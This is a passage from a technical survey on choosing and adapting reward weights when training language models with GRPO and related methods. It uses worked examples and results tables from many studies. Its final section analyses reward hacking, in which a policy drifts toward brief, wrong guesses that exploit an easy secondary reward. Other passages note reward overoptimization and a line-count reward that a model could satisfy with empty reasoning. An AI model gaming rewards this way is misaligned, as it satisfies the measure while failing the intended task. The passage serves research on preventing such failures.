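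Smaller weights might still have had a limited effect under GRPO, because normalisation cancels the weight in groups where every answer is wrong.

Under GRPO, AIME accuracy rises with each reduction in the length weight, by 3.1 points in total. That is only about one more problem solved, so the trend is plausible but uncertain.

### Searched weights against hand-set or equal weights

None of the language-model studies in this section gave grid search and hand-tuning the same number of training runs. A fair test would give each method, say, ten runs, pick the best weights from each using the same validation questions, and retrain with both sets of weights on several seeds. The available evidence is less direct and mostly shows how much performance changes with the weights.

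GDPO's sweep comes closest, since equal weights are one of its four settings. Choosing the best of the four by average accuracy would raise GRPO from 68.3 to 68.8 per cent and GDPO from 68.8 to 69.3. That gain is small for four times the training compute, and chance could explain it. If the four settings were equally good and results varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best would typically beat their average by about half a point. The gain is also measured on the same benchmarks used to choose the setting, so it might be smaller on new questions.

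Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, compared three hand-set weight combinations. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, each 0 or 1. The results are averages over each run's best checkpoints, meaning those that no other checkpoint beats on one quality without being worse on another.

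| Weights for accuracy, conciseness, clarity | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 83.2% | 701 | 0.962 |
| 0.334, 0.333, 0.333 | 83.2% | 687 | 0.935 |
| 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 83.7% | 650 | 0.970 |

Accuracy doesn't fall even though its weight drops from twice each secondary weight to two thirds of it. The combination meant to favour efficiency has the best figure in every column. Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other algorithms, REINFORCE and RLOO. Accuracy varied across the three combinations by 2.0 points with REINFORCE and 1.0 point with RLOO, and the efficiency weights gave the shortest responses with both.

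*Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO models trained with fixed weights to models trained with weights redrawn at random throughout training. The random weights were equal on average, and the prompts did not mention them. The table gives the best weighted total among three sampled responses, always scored with the fixed weights.

| Task | Fixed weights | Result with fixed weights | Result with random weights |
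|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, questions that need several documents | Final answer three times each document | 0.711 | 0.712 |
| EUREQA, chains of five linked facts | Equal | 0.212 | 0.216 |
| ToolRL, calling software tools | Equal | 0.921 | 0.902 |
| Maze, collecting items on the way to an exit | Equal | 0.432 | 0.414 |

MuSiQue is the most informative row because its hand-set weights count the final answer three times as much as finding each supporting document. Random weights did equally well, even though the score used the hand-set weights and so should have favoured the model trained on them. The best final answer among 30 samples also scored almost the same, at 0.447 with hand-set weights and 0.445 with random ones. One likely reason is that the rewards support each other, since a model that finds the right documents is more likely to answer correctly.

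These results suggest that changing a weight by a factor of three or four often matters little, but that conclusion does not extend to larger changes. In the image-generation experiment described earlier, raising one weight from 1 to 10 improved the corresponding reward but worsened the other two. When rewards differ widely in spread, equal weights can also have very unequal effects, as the translation experiments showed. A team with a small budget will probably learn more from one run with a secondary weight cut to a tenth of its original value than from several runs with smaller changes.

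### Cheaper ways to search

A team can vary one weight at a time and leave the others at their hand-set values. With three free weights and five levels each, this takes 13 runs (one baseline and 12 others) instead of the 125 needed to try every combination. But the best value of one weight can depend on the others, because strengthening one reward weakens the rest. The team therefore needs a final run to check that the best values work together.

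Random search draws every weight at random, usually on a logarithmic scale. Unlike in a grid search, the number of runs does not depend on the number of rewards. If the held-out measure were free of noise, 20 draws would have a 64 per cent chance of including a combination from the best 5 per cent of the range, and 59 draws would have a 95 per cent chance. Random search also wastes fewer runs on weights that don't matter. If only one of three weights has any effect, a grid of 125 runs tests five values of it, while 20 random draws test 20.

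Bayesian search fits a statistical model that predicts the held-out score from the weights, and uses it to choose the next combination to try. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, argue that this is impractical for designing whole reward functions, because fitting the model would first require many full training runs. Their argument is weaker for weights, which are only a few numbers, than for a reward function, which is a program whose structure can change. None of the language-model studies in this section used random or Bayesian search to choose weights, so the advantages of both methods are theoretical here.

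Short trial runs reduce the compute needed to test each combination of weights, but not the number of combinations. They work only if the early ranking matches the final one, which is doubtful when one reward is easier to learn than another. In GDPO's experiments, the smallest model's correctness fell at first while it learned the length limit, so a 100-step trial would have ended near the low point and made every length weight look harmful. A trial should therefore continue well past the point where the easiest reward stops improving.

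All trials in a search also need to run for the same number of steps, because comparing a short run of one set of rewards with a long run of another would mainly measure training time. Ahmadi and colleagues tested a set of five added rewards for 300 steps and reached 59.1 per cent accuracy. They then selected three sets of five from the search results, trained each for 500 steps, and reached between 64.4 and 66.0 per cent.

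A team can also reject bad candidates before training anything. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, did this for driving agents in a racing video game, not for language models. They had a collection of paired driving clips, with a label for which clip in each pair was better. For every candidate reward function, they counted how often it ranked a pair the same way as the label, and calculated

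alignment = (agreements − disagreements) / number of pairs.

A candidate that agrees on 80 pairs out of 100 scores 0.6, and one that ranks at random scores about 0. Only the candidates with the highest alignment went on to training.

The same check could screen weights for a language model. The question-answering team could take 200 pairs of existing responses, mark the better one in each, and discard any set of weights that often gives the worse response a higher total reward. This would need no GPU time beyond the scoring. But it can only catch problems that appear in those responses, and a policy may later find ways to earn reward that none of them contain.

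### Letting a language model write the rewards

Automated reward search goes further and changes the reward functions themselves. Ahmadi and colleagues used it to train Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems that Pradipta used. Three base rewards were always active, two for format and one for the answer. Each round of the search had four steps.

1. Kimi K2, a large language model, wrote ten new reward functions as short Python programs.
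2. Automatic checks rejected any program that was unsafe or did not run.
3. For each remaining candidate, the researchers trained the model for 500 GRPO steps on the base rewards plus that candidate.
4. They ranked the candidates by the trained models' test results and included the ranking in Kimi K2's next prompt.

Five rounds of search produced 50 candidate programs in about 40 hours on one GPU. The search does not tune separate weights, because each program's range of scores acts as its weight.

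| Rewards added to the three base rewards | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 43.8% |
| Best single candidate | 64.9% |
| Top three | 58.5% |
| Top five | 65.1% |
| Five, one from each round | 66.0% |
| Top ten | 64.8% |
| Five at random | 2.4% |

The best single candidate reward gives 3 points if the reasoning has at least three non-empty lines, 2 for two lines, 1 for one line, and −1 if the reasoning block is missing. It doesn't check the answer. The trained model typically wrote six lines, so most responses would earn the full 3 points and the reward would rarely affect the advantages late in training. It probably helps mostly early in training, by getting the model to reason in steps.

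Ahmadi and colleagues ranked the candidates on the same 1,319 test questions used for the final results. They ranked by F1, which combines precision and recall, but under their definitions F1 equals 2a / (1 + a), where a is accuracy, so ranking by accuracy would give the same order. With a standard deviation of 1.7 points between seeds, the best of 50 equally good candidates should score about 4 points above the average by chance. Selection on the test set therefore can't explain the best candidate's 21-point gain, but it could easily explain the differences among the larger sets of added rewards, which they also treat as indistinguishable.

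The top-three model scored low for a different reason. The test counted an answer only if it was inside the correct tags. When the researchers also accepted correct answers outside the tags, the model's score rose 9.2 points to 67.7 per cent, compared with 67.3 per cent for the best set in the table with the same scoring. A search that selects by strict accuracy can therefore reject a set of rewards because of a formatting problem that a better parser would solve.

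The evidence that feedback between rounds improved the search is weak. The average F1 of the candidates rose from 0.596 in the first round to 0.632 in the last, compared with 0.609 for the base rewards alone. But three of the 50 candidates failed badly, and a single failure with an F1 near 0.06 lowers the average of a ten-candidate round by about 0.05, which is more than the entire rise. The median also increased overall. The search had no control in which Kimi K2 wrote 50 candidates without seeing earlier results.

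Ahmadi and colleagues take the collapse of the random set as evidence that the ranked feedback produced the gain, but that set was a single draw that included the worst candidate in the pool. If the three failures are the only disastrous candidates, 72 per cent of random draws of five would contain none of them. The result shows how much damage one bad reward can do. Ahmadi and colleagues attribute the three failures to large penalties that applied whether or not the answer was correct.

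Accuracy varied far more between candidate rewards than between weights in the previous comparisons. The worst candidate left the model at about 3 per cent accuracy and the best raised it to 64.9 per cent, so a team may gain more by testing different rewards than by tuning the weights of a fixed set. The team would still need to read the winning programs, because a model can easily satisfy a reward for line count with empty reasoning.

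Outside language-model training, Ma and colleagues compared automated search with the years of expert work behind GT Sophy, a racing agent whose reward function specialists had refined by hand until the agent could beat top human players. In the automated system, GPT-4o wrote the reward components and set their weights, while GPT-4.1 compared the trained agents using video and driving data. One of the researchers gave written feedback on the best agent in each round. Trial agents trained for 300 epochs, while a final agent needed 1,500, which takes about ten days.

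Ma and colleagues report that the system produced agents competitive with GT Sophy. This is evidence that search can match expert tuning. However, the experiments used one car on one track, and a racing agent learns from the simulator's physics, not from text.

In robotics and other control tasks, Li, Tan and Wang compared search methods that could each train the same number of candidates. Earlier methods follow a fixed rule, such as always improving the best candidate so far. In seven robot-hand tasks, 77 per cent of the candidates from one such method neither beat the current best nor appeared in any later prompt, so they had no effect on the rest of the search. They instead let a language-model agent read the full record of scores, training curves and errors before writing the next batch. Across ten robot-hand tasks, the agent's average success rate was 29.9 per cent higher, in relative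 terms, than the average of the five automated methods it was compared with. The experiment did not include a human designer with the same budget.

### Stating the weights in the prompt

All the searches above train a new model for every candidate set of weights. A team can avoid this by training a single model on many combinations of weights. Each training prompt states a different combination, and the trainer uses it to score the responses. Every response in a group must have the same stated weights, because GRPO compares their total rewards. After training, the team can try a new combination by editing the prompt, so one training run could replace the whole grid.

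The method depends on the model learning to follow the stated weights. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested this with GRPO on the maze task, where a 4-billion-parameter model writes a list of moves. The model receives separate rewards for reaching the exit, collecting gold, collecting diamonds and avoiding lava. The researchers built the mazes so that no route can do well on all four, so different weights should lead to different routes.

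The model ignored the weights in its prompt. Its best total among three responses was 0.205 whether the prompt stated equal or random weights, and sampling six responses did not improve it. On the same mazes, the model scored 0.341 before training, and ordinary GRPO with fixed weights scored 0.432. The run with weights in the prompt scored below the untrained model, which suggests that it failed at the task as well as at following the weights.

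GRPO makes such a failure hard to reverse. Once the model writes nearly the same route every time, the outputs in each group earn the same reward. That leaves no training signal, so the model can't learn to respond to the weights.

This is one run on an artificial task built to make the rewards conflict, so it does not rule out the approach. Lu and colleagues cite several earlier methods that train language models with the weights in the input, and others that train separate models and merge them in chosen proportions. A team trying stated weights can test for this problem early in training by giving the model the same question with two very different sets of weights and checking whether the responses change in the intended direction.

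## Changing the weights during training

A search looks for one set of weights for a whole run, but the best weights may differ between stages because rewards level off at different times. In GDPO's mathematics experiments, the length reward levelled off long before correctness did. The main reward can also level off first. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used equal weights to train a model to call tools. The correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, and the format reward began to rise quickly only after that.

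A saturated reward contributes nothing to the advantages if its scores tie exactly, but if they still vary slightly, it can outweigh a reward the policy is only starting to learn. He et al. illustrate this with four responses and two equally weighted rewards. Scores on the old reward are near its ceiling of 1 and differ only by noise. On the new reward, the first response scores 0.04 and the others score 0.

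| Response | Old reward, distance from mean | New reward, distance from mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.03 | +0.03 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.03 | −0.01 | +1.63 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.82 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.82 |

GRPO reinforces the response that scored higher by chance instead of the one that made progress. Normalising each reward separately does not solve this, because it scales the noise up to the size of the real difference.

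Lu and colleagues also argue against fixed weights on geometric grounds, because a weighted sum can miss parts of the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no reward can rise without another falling. Suppose three policies score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.45 on accuracy, and 0.1, 0.9 and 0.45 on brevity. If the weights add up to 1, the third policy always totals 0.45, while the better of the other two totals at least 0.5, so no fixed weights select the third. But a policy that chose between the first two with equal probability would average 0.5 on both rewards and beat the third. Language models already sample their responses, so the argument matters only when training fails to find such a mixture.

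### Rewarding progress on the Pareto front

Lu and colleagues' first method uses hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible outcomes a set of checkpoints covers. With two rewards, such as accuracy and brevity, each checkpoint is a point on a graph with one reward on each axis. The origin and each point are opposite corners of a rectangle, and the hypervolume is the total area these rectangles cover, counting overlaps once.

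Suppose one checkpoint scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for brevity, and another scores 0.6 and 0.9. If each pair of scores is drawn as a rectangle from the origin, the two rectangles together cover an area of 0.64. A new checkpoint at 0.7 and 0.8 raises this to 0.67, so it contributes 0.03. A checkpoint at 0.7 and 0.4 lies inside the first rectangle and contributes nothing.

The team chooses the weights by hand. After each update, the trainer measures the policy on validation questions and calculates its hypervolume contribution, ΔHV. In the next step, it multiplies every response's weighted sum by

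0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(ΔHV),

where tanh is a function that nearly equals its input for small values. The multiplier is 0.545 after a contribution of 0.03 and 0.5 after a contribution of zero.

This does not change the balance between the rewards, because every response gets the same multiplier. It has no effect under GRPO as usually defined, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the multiplier. The standard forms of REINFORCE and RLOO omit that division, so with them the multiplier makes updates larger after a checkpoint that extends the front.

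The results fit this reading. Lu and colleagues added the multiplier to the three hand-set weight combinations from the previous section. Under GRPO, accuracy changed by −0.7 to +1.8 points and average length by −82 to +81 tokens. These differences are probably due to variation between runs. Under REINFORCE, the multiplier improved accuracy, length and clarity for two of the three combinations, with accuracy gains of 1.2 and 1.6 points.

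### Learning weights from gradients

Lu and colleagues' second method does change the balance. The gradient of reward i, written gᵢ, is the direction in which the model's parameters would move to raise that reward fastest. Each step has three parts.

1. The trainer calculates a separate gradient for every reward.
2. It measures each reward's influence, Iᵢ = gᵢ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ). This is large when the reward's own gradient is large or points the same way as the others.
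3. It multiplies each weight by exp(ηIᵢ/μ), where η sets the speed and μ damps the change, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

For example, gradients of (2, 0) and (1, 1) add up to (3, 1), which gives influences of 6 and 4. If both weights start at 0.5 and η/μ is 0.1, the new weights are 0.55 and 0.45. A reward that conflicts with the others tends to lose weight. Lu and colleagues start from equal weights and shrink η over time, which bounds the ratio between any two weights.

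In their run, the weight on conciseness fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. The table compares this method under GRPO to the fixed weights. The last row comes from the hypervolume experiment, which used a different learning-rate schedule and ordinary clipping.

| Weights | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from gradients | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |
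| Fixed, favouring accuracy | 83.6% | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed, equal | 83.0% | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed, favouring efficiency | 83.5% | 842 | 0.950 |
| Fixed, favouring efficiency, other training settings | 83.7% | 650 | 0.970 |

The learned weights clearly beat the three fixed combinations in the same experiment, but fixed weights did about as well under the other settings. Under REINFORCE, learned weights reached 80.2 per cent with 1,202 tokens, while equal fixed weights in the hypervolume experiment reached 79.8 per cent with only 872 tokens. The learning-rate schedule and clipping therefore mattered at least as much as the weighting method.

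Lu and colleagues also report limited gains on Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where shorter responses consistently meant lower accuracy. Reweighting cannot remove such a conflict.

Computing the extra gradients slows training. When He and colleagues timed the method with two rewards, each training step took about 160 per cent longer for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and nearly 190 per cent longer for a 3-billion-parameter one.

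### Weighting by relative spread

SAW, short for Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting, avoids this cost by using only the scores. For each reward, it calculates the coefficient of variation across the whole batch,

CV = standard deviation / mean,

and sets the reward's weight to its share of the total. If a reward can be zero or negative, SAW first subtracts the lowest possible score. The weights depend only on the current batch, and the calculation added less than 3 per cent to the time per step.

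In the four-response example, the CV is about 0.02 for the old reward and 1.73 for the new one, so their weights become 0.01 and 0.99. The first response's advantage rises from 0 to +1.73, and the second's falls from +1.63 to −0.56.

If responses earn a 0-or-1 reward with probability p, its CV is √((1 − p)/p). Multiplying the CV by the reward's standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), gives 1 − p. So if all prompts are equally hard, each such reward's influence under SAW with GRPO is proportional to how often responses fail to earn it. A correctness reward earned 95 per cent of the time would have a tenth of the influence of a format reward earned half the time.

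A team may not want SAW to shift weight away from the first reward to saturate if that reward is the main one. In the tool-calling run, SAW moved weight from correctness to format. A team can multiply SAW's weights by its own priorities, but it then has to choose those priorities by hand or by search.

He and colleagues compared SAW with equal weights on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The table shows overall accuracy.

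| Model | GRPO, equal | GRPO, SAW | GDPO, equal | GDPO, SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 32.55% | 33.53% | 33.82% | 34.02% |
| 3B | 36.27% | 36.35% | 35.58% | 36.62% |

SAW scored higher in all four pairs, by 0.1 to 1.0 points. Each score is the average of four evaluation runs, which reduces noise in testing but not variation between training runs, so the smallest gains may be due to chance. On summaries of Reddit posts, SAW raised a combined score for quality and conciseness from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20 under GRPO, and from 18.80 to 19.07 under GDPO. The same judge model supplied both the training rewards and these scores, so they are not a held-out measure.

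The CV also depends on where a scale starts. A readability score with a mean of 0.9 and a spread of 0.05 has a CV of 0.056. Adding 1 to every score would lower the CV to 0.026, even though the responses are the same. He and colleagues list this as a limitation, particularly for learned rewards without known bounds.

### Weighting by the room left to improve

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by a reward's average instead of its spread. Its method, SA-MRPO, has three steps.

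1. For each reward, the trainer calculates s, the position of the batch average between the lowest and highest possible scores, from 0 to 1.
2. It multiplies the nominal weight by (1 − s)^γ, where the exponent γ sets how strongly saturation counts.
3. It normalises and combines the rewards as GDPO does, using these weights.

When γ = 0, the method is GDPO. Suppose correctness averages 0.5, brevity averages 0.95, and their nominal weights are equal. Correctness then gets 1.8 times the weight of brevity when γ = 0.25, 5.6 times when γ = 0.75, and 10 times when γ = 1.

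The change can make training discourage a response it would otherwise reinforce. If a brief, wrong response has a normalised score of +1.5 for brevity and −1 for correctness, GDPO reinforces it, but Wang and colleagues' formula discourages it when the exponent γ is greater than ln(1.5)/ln(0.5/0.05) ≈ 0.18.

They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on mathematics with rewards for correctness and length, using three seeds per setting. The table shows the average rewards in evaluation.

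| Method | Correctness | Length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.327 | 0.419 |
| GDPO | 0.448 | 0.997 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.25 | 0.476 | 0.986 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.485 | 0.966 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 0.533 | 0.923 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 1 | 0.540 | 0.899 |
| SAW, with separate normalisation | 0.510 | 0.927 |

The exponent γ controls the trade-off between length and correctness. At γ = 0.75, SA-MRPO scores higher than SAW on correctness with nearly the same length reward. The comparison with GDPO is less fair because SA-MRPO was tested at four settings and GDPO at only one. A smaller fixed length weight might have moved GDPO along the same trade-off.

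Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 47.8 per cent before training, 49.9 with SA-MRPO at γ = 0.75, 47.4 with SAW and 42.6 with GDPO. Responses averaged 2,212 tokens before training, 856 with SA-MRPO and 487 with GDPO. SA-MRPO's accuracy gain is uncertain because it is only about one standard deviation between seeds and SA-MRPO had only two runs. The evidence is stronger that SA-MRPO kept the model's accuracy while cutting response length by about 60 per cent. GDPO, at its one setting, shortened responses further but lost accuracy.

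In single training runs on other mathematics tasks, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, although more of its responses exceeded the length limit in ten of them. In programming, its code passed more tests on three of four benchmarks but crashed or failed to compile more often on three.

A reward may be well below its maximum even when the policy can't raise it much. If half the questions are too hard for the model, correctness keeps a large weight but can't rise much. An unimportant secondary reward with an unreachable maximum can also keep a large weight, which would take weight away from correctness.

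Errors in a reward can also make the room for improvement look larger than it is. If brevity averages 0.95 but a faulty scorer sets 30 per cent of the scores to zero, the average drops to 0.665. At γ = 1, brevity's weight then becomes 6.7 times as large, even though its score is less reliable. Wang and colleagues tested this by zeroing a share of the length rewards for a 3-billion-parameter model, which normally gained about 10 to 12 points of correctness from training. At 10 per cent corruption, no method lost more than 0.4 points. At 30 per cent, SA-MRPO lost 2.1 to 2.7 points, SAW 2.3 and GDPO 5.9, while DVAO, which adapts weights to the variance of the rewards, lost 10.2. Each figure comes from one run, but adaptive weighting can evidently be either more or less robust than fixed weights.

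### Adjusting weights towards targets

The methods so far determine automatically which reward needs attention. A team can instead set how good each secondary quality has to be. *What to Edit Next* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2026) does this for a model in Alibaba's Qwen App that suggests about six further edits to a user's image. The main reward predicts which suggestions users will click. The others cover valid output, similarity to the original model's writing, length, diversity and, in the final version, whether an edit is possible on the image.

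Only the length and diversity weights change. Both start at 0.5 and can range from 0 to 1. The targets are an average length reward of at least 0.80 and no more than 5 per cent of lists with a diversity score below 0.2. After each batch, the trainer updates a running average of each measurement and changes the corresponding weight by a tenth of the gap between that average and its target. The weight rises if the target is missed and falls if it is more than met. If the running average for length is 0.70, the length weight rises by 0.01 per batch. At 0.90, it falls by 0.01.

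The upper limit matters because strong pressure for diversity can lead the model to invent objects that are not in the picture. However, once the weight reaches the limit, it stops rising even if training never meets the target.

In a matched comparison, the adaptive rule reduced redundancy within lists from 20.8 to 9.6 per cent. A fixed diversity weight at the upper limit might have achieved some of this reduction, since the rule raises the weight whenever too many lists are repetitive. A live test with millions of users showed large gains for the full system over a prompted model, but it did not isolate the effect of changing the weights.

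### Setting a floor for a reward

The constraint approach gives this kind of rule a mathematical basis. Suppose the question-answering team wants the highest possible correctness, provided at least 90 per cent of responses are brief. The trainer maximises

average correctness + λ × (average brevity − 0.9),

where λ is a Lagrange multiplier that acts as the weight of brevity. After each step, it updates λ to max(0, λ + η × (0.9 − average brevity)), where η sets the speed. With η = 0.1, λ rises by 0.04 when half the responses are brief and falls by 0.005 when 95 per cent are.

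If λ settles at 0.3, for example, raising the floor by one percentage point would lower correctness by about 0.3 points. The team chooses the floor, and training finds this tradeoff. If the floor is unreachable, however, λ keeps rising and training increasingly favors brevity over correctness.

Before GRPO existed, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for language models in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They were concerned that pushing a learned reward too high eventually makes responses worse. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), researchers first train policies to maximise the reward and plot its score against a more trusted evaluation, to find the level beyond which the reward stops being a good guide. They then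 train a new policy to reach that level while staying close to the original model. Once it does, the multiplier falls, which weakens the incentive to increase the reward further. The drawback is that finding the level takes extra training runs and a trusted evaluation.

Later work uses constraints for other purposes. *Safe RLHF* (Dai and colleagues, 2023) maximises helpfulness subject to limits on harm, and *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) applies the Lagrangian approach to shortening reasoning with GRPO. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) examines how multipliers interact with GRPO's normalisation. It defines each constraint as a maximum violation rate and rescales the multipliers so that they and the main reward's weight add up to 1.

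Their main test trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan driving routes. The constraints were to avoid collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each at least 99 per cent of the time. The main reward covered qualities such as progress and comfort. The table shows the overall driving score on real scenes, which was 0.651 before this training.

| Weights | Raw scores added | Separate normalisation |
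|---|---|---|
| Fixed, equal | 0.445 | 0.490 |
| Fixed, hand-tuned | 0.463 | 0.623 |
| Lagrange multipliers | 0.743 | 0.774 |

The hand-tuned weights put 0.8 on the reward for staying in the drivable area, the original model's weakest point. They helped considerably when combined with separate normalisation, but only the multipliers improved on the original model. The test favours constraints, because the overall score drops to zero for any scene with a serious violation. It also includes only one hand-tuned combination, so a search might have found better fixed weights.

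When the trainer added raw scores, the drivable-area multiplier accounted for almost all the weight, yet compliance stayed below its target while progress kept rising. This was probably because GRPO's normalisation cancelled the effect of the main reward's small weight in groups where the responses tied on every constraint. When the trainer normalised each reward separately, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps.

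Girgis and colleagues also trained models on GSM8K, with brevity as the main reward and minimum levels for correctness, format and whole-number answers. With separate normalisation, their method was more accurate than GDPO at all three model sizes. At 1.5 billion parameters, it scored 71.2 per cent against GDPO's 62.9, with responses of almost equal length. At 7 billion, it scored 88.7 against 76.8, but its responses were twice as long, so part of that gain came from giving up brevity for accuracy. Training with constraints is not always stable, and the section on exploiting the easier reward describes a test in which one constrained method collapsed.

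### What changing weights cost

Every method replaces some weights with other settings. The table lists these and the fixed weights in each comparison.

| Method | Settings to choose | Fixed weights in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | Starting weights, range of the multiplier | Three hand-set combinations, one equal |
| Gradients | Speed, damping, schedule | The same three |
| SAW | Lowest possible scores, optional priorities | Equal |
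| SA-MRPO | Exponent, score bounds, nominal weights | One GDPO setting |
| Targets | Targets, smoothing, speed, upper limit | One setting |
| Multipliers | Floors, speed | Equal and one hand-tuned for driving; one GDPO setting for GSM8K |

None of these comparisons includes a search over fixed weights with the same number of runs. Targets and floors are still easier to choose than weights because they describe outcomes. An exponent is no easier to choose than a weight, and the best value varied between studies. Wang and colleagues preferred 0.75 for the 7-billion-parameter model, while 0.5 gave the highest average accuracy in a separate study of a 3-billion-parameter model.

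Changing the weights also makes the total reward useless for tracking progress. Suppose the correctness reward stays at 0.6 and the brevity reward at 0.95 while their weights move from 0.5 each to 0.8 and 0.2. The total falls from 0.775 to 0.67 even though the policy has not changed. A team therefore needs to log each raw reward and each weight, and compare runs on a held-out measure.

The team can also use the logged weights for a simple test of whether changing the weights during training helped. They train again with fixed weights equal to the adaptive run's averages. If the second run does as well, the adaptive method was useful for finding good weights, and later runs can keep those weights fixed.

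## How a policy comes to exploit the easier reward

A "weak" reward can mean one that has little influence on the advantages, or one that a policy can satisfy without doing the task. When a reward has little influence, the quality it measures barely improves during training. A policy may exploit a reward that is easy to satisfy, as the translation model did when it raised its readability score by writing in English.

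Neglecting a reward is often harmless. A saturated format reward drops out of the advantages, as *Goldilocks RL* (2026) also proves, but this isn't a problem if every response has the right format.

A policy can start to exploit a reward it previously neglected, even if that reward's weight stays the same. This happens because GRPO's normalisation cancels the effect of a small weight when all the responses in a group tie on the main reward. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) warns that such a tie doesn't mean the responses are correct, since they may all agree on a wrong answer.

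The secondary reward can also override the main one when both vary. *GDEPO* (2026) shows that a correct response can get a negative advantage because of its other rewards. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026) call this kind of override "advantage priority inversion" in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*. They point out that a smaller secondary weight makes it rarer but cannot rule it out.

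In the earlier group of 16 responses, for example, separate normalisation reinforced the one brief, wrong answer. Any brevity weight above 0.26 gives that answer a positive advantage. In a group of 64 with the same pattern, the threshold is 0.13.

### Why equal treatment favours the easier reward

Li and colleagues explain exploitation with a model of a single prompt and two rewards, each 0 or 1. The policy chooses among three kinds of response. In the question-answering example, they would be:

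- **An empty response**, which earns neither reward.
- **A guess**, which is always brief and is right with probability η.
- **A worked answer**, which is both right and brief with probability η. Otherwise it is long, and it is right with probability ρ.

The number η measures how compatible the two rewards are. If η is 0, no response can earn both. The number ρ measures how reliably an honest attempt that does not earn both rewards still earns the main one.

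With both weights at 1, a guess earns 1 + η on average and a worked answer earns 2η + (1 − η)ρ. The guess therefore earns (1 − η)(1 − ρ) more, which is positive unless η or ρ is 1. This is because a guess always gets the brevity reward, while a worked answer may miss the correctness reward. If ρ is 0.9 and η is 0.1, a guess averages 1.10 and a worked answer 1.01, although the guess is right 10 per cent of the time and the worked answer 91 per cent.

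Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average update then drives the share of guesses towards 100 per cent, whatever mix of responses the policy starts with. The result holds for any rule that treats the two rewards alike and scores a response higher for earning one of them than for earning neither. It also holds for Dr.GRPO.

A policy can seem to improve before it exploits the easier reward. In one calculation with the values above, the policy starts with 50 per cent empty responses, 45 per cent worked answers and 5 per cent guesses. Worked answers become more common at first, because they score higher than empty responses and the policy samples them often. Once empty responses have almost disappeared, worked answers are compared mainly with guesses, which score higher, so their share falls. Guesses reach 99 per cent after about 10,000 small updates.

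Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the team wants. If the team values brevity as much as correctness, the policy is doing what the team wants. If the team's true weights are v for correctness and u for brevity, the worked answer is better for the team whenever ρv is greater than u. With true weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the worked answer in the example is worth 0.83 and the guess 0.19.

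### How small the secondary weight must be

If correctness keeps a weight of 1 and brevity gets a weight of w, the worked answer has the higher average reward when w is less than ρ. Under Dr.GRPO, training settles on worked answers under exactly the same condition. If an honest attempt succeeds 30 per cent of the time, the brevity weight has to stay below 0.3.

Under GRPO, the limit also depends on the starting policy. Li and colleagues calculated it for groups of eight responses and two rewards that no single response can earn together. The table gives the largest safe brevity weight. "None" means that guesses took over at every weight they tried, down to 0.001.

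| Success rate of worked answers (ρ) | Dr.GRPO | GRPO, starting with 85% worked answers | GRPO, starting with 60% guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | None |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | None | None |

The GRPO limits come from numerical calculations, not a theorem. At success rates of 0.75 or more, GRPO allows a larger brevity weight than Dr.GRPO does, and any brevity weight below the correctness weight is safe. As shown earlier, GRPO's normalisation heavily penalises a single guess among right answers even when the two weights are almost equal.

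On hard prompts, the same normalisation helps guessing persist. Suppose worked answers succeed 20 per cent of the time and the brevity reward has a tiny weight. A policy that nearly always works the problem out produces one guess in a group of eight responses. The guess's advantage depends on how many of the other seven are correct.

| Right answers among the other seven | Probability | Advantage of the guess | Contribution to its average |
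|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.0% | +2.65 | +0.55 |
| 1 | 36.7% | −0.38 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 27.5% | −0.58 | −0.16 |
| 3 or more | 14.8% | −0.84 on average | −0.12 |

The contributions add up to an average of +0.13, so training makes guesses more common even though a guess is never right. The reinforcement in the few groups without a right answer outweighs the penalties in all the others. At a success rate of 30 per cent, the average is −0.37 and training makes guesses less common. Under Dr.GRPO, the average is ⅞ × (w − ρ), which is negative whenever the weight w is below the success rate ρ.

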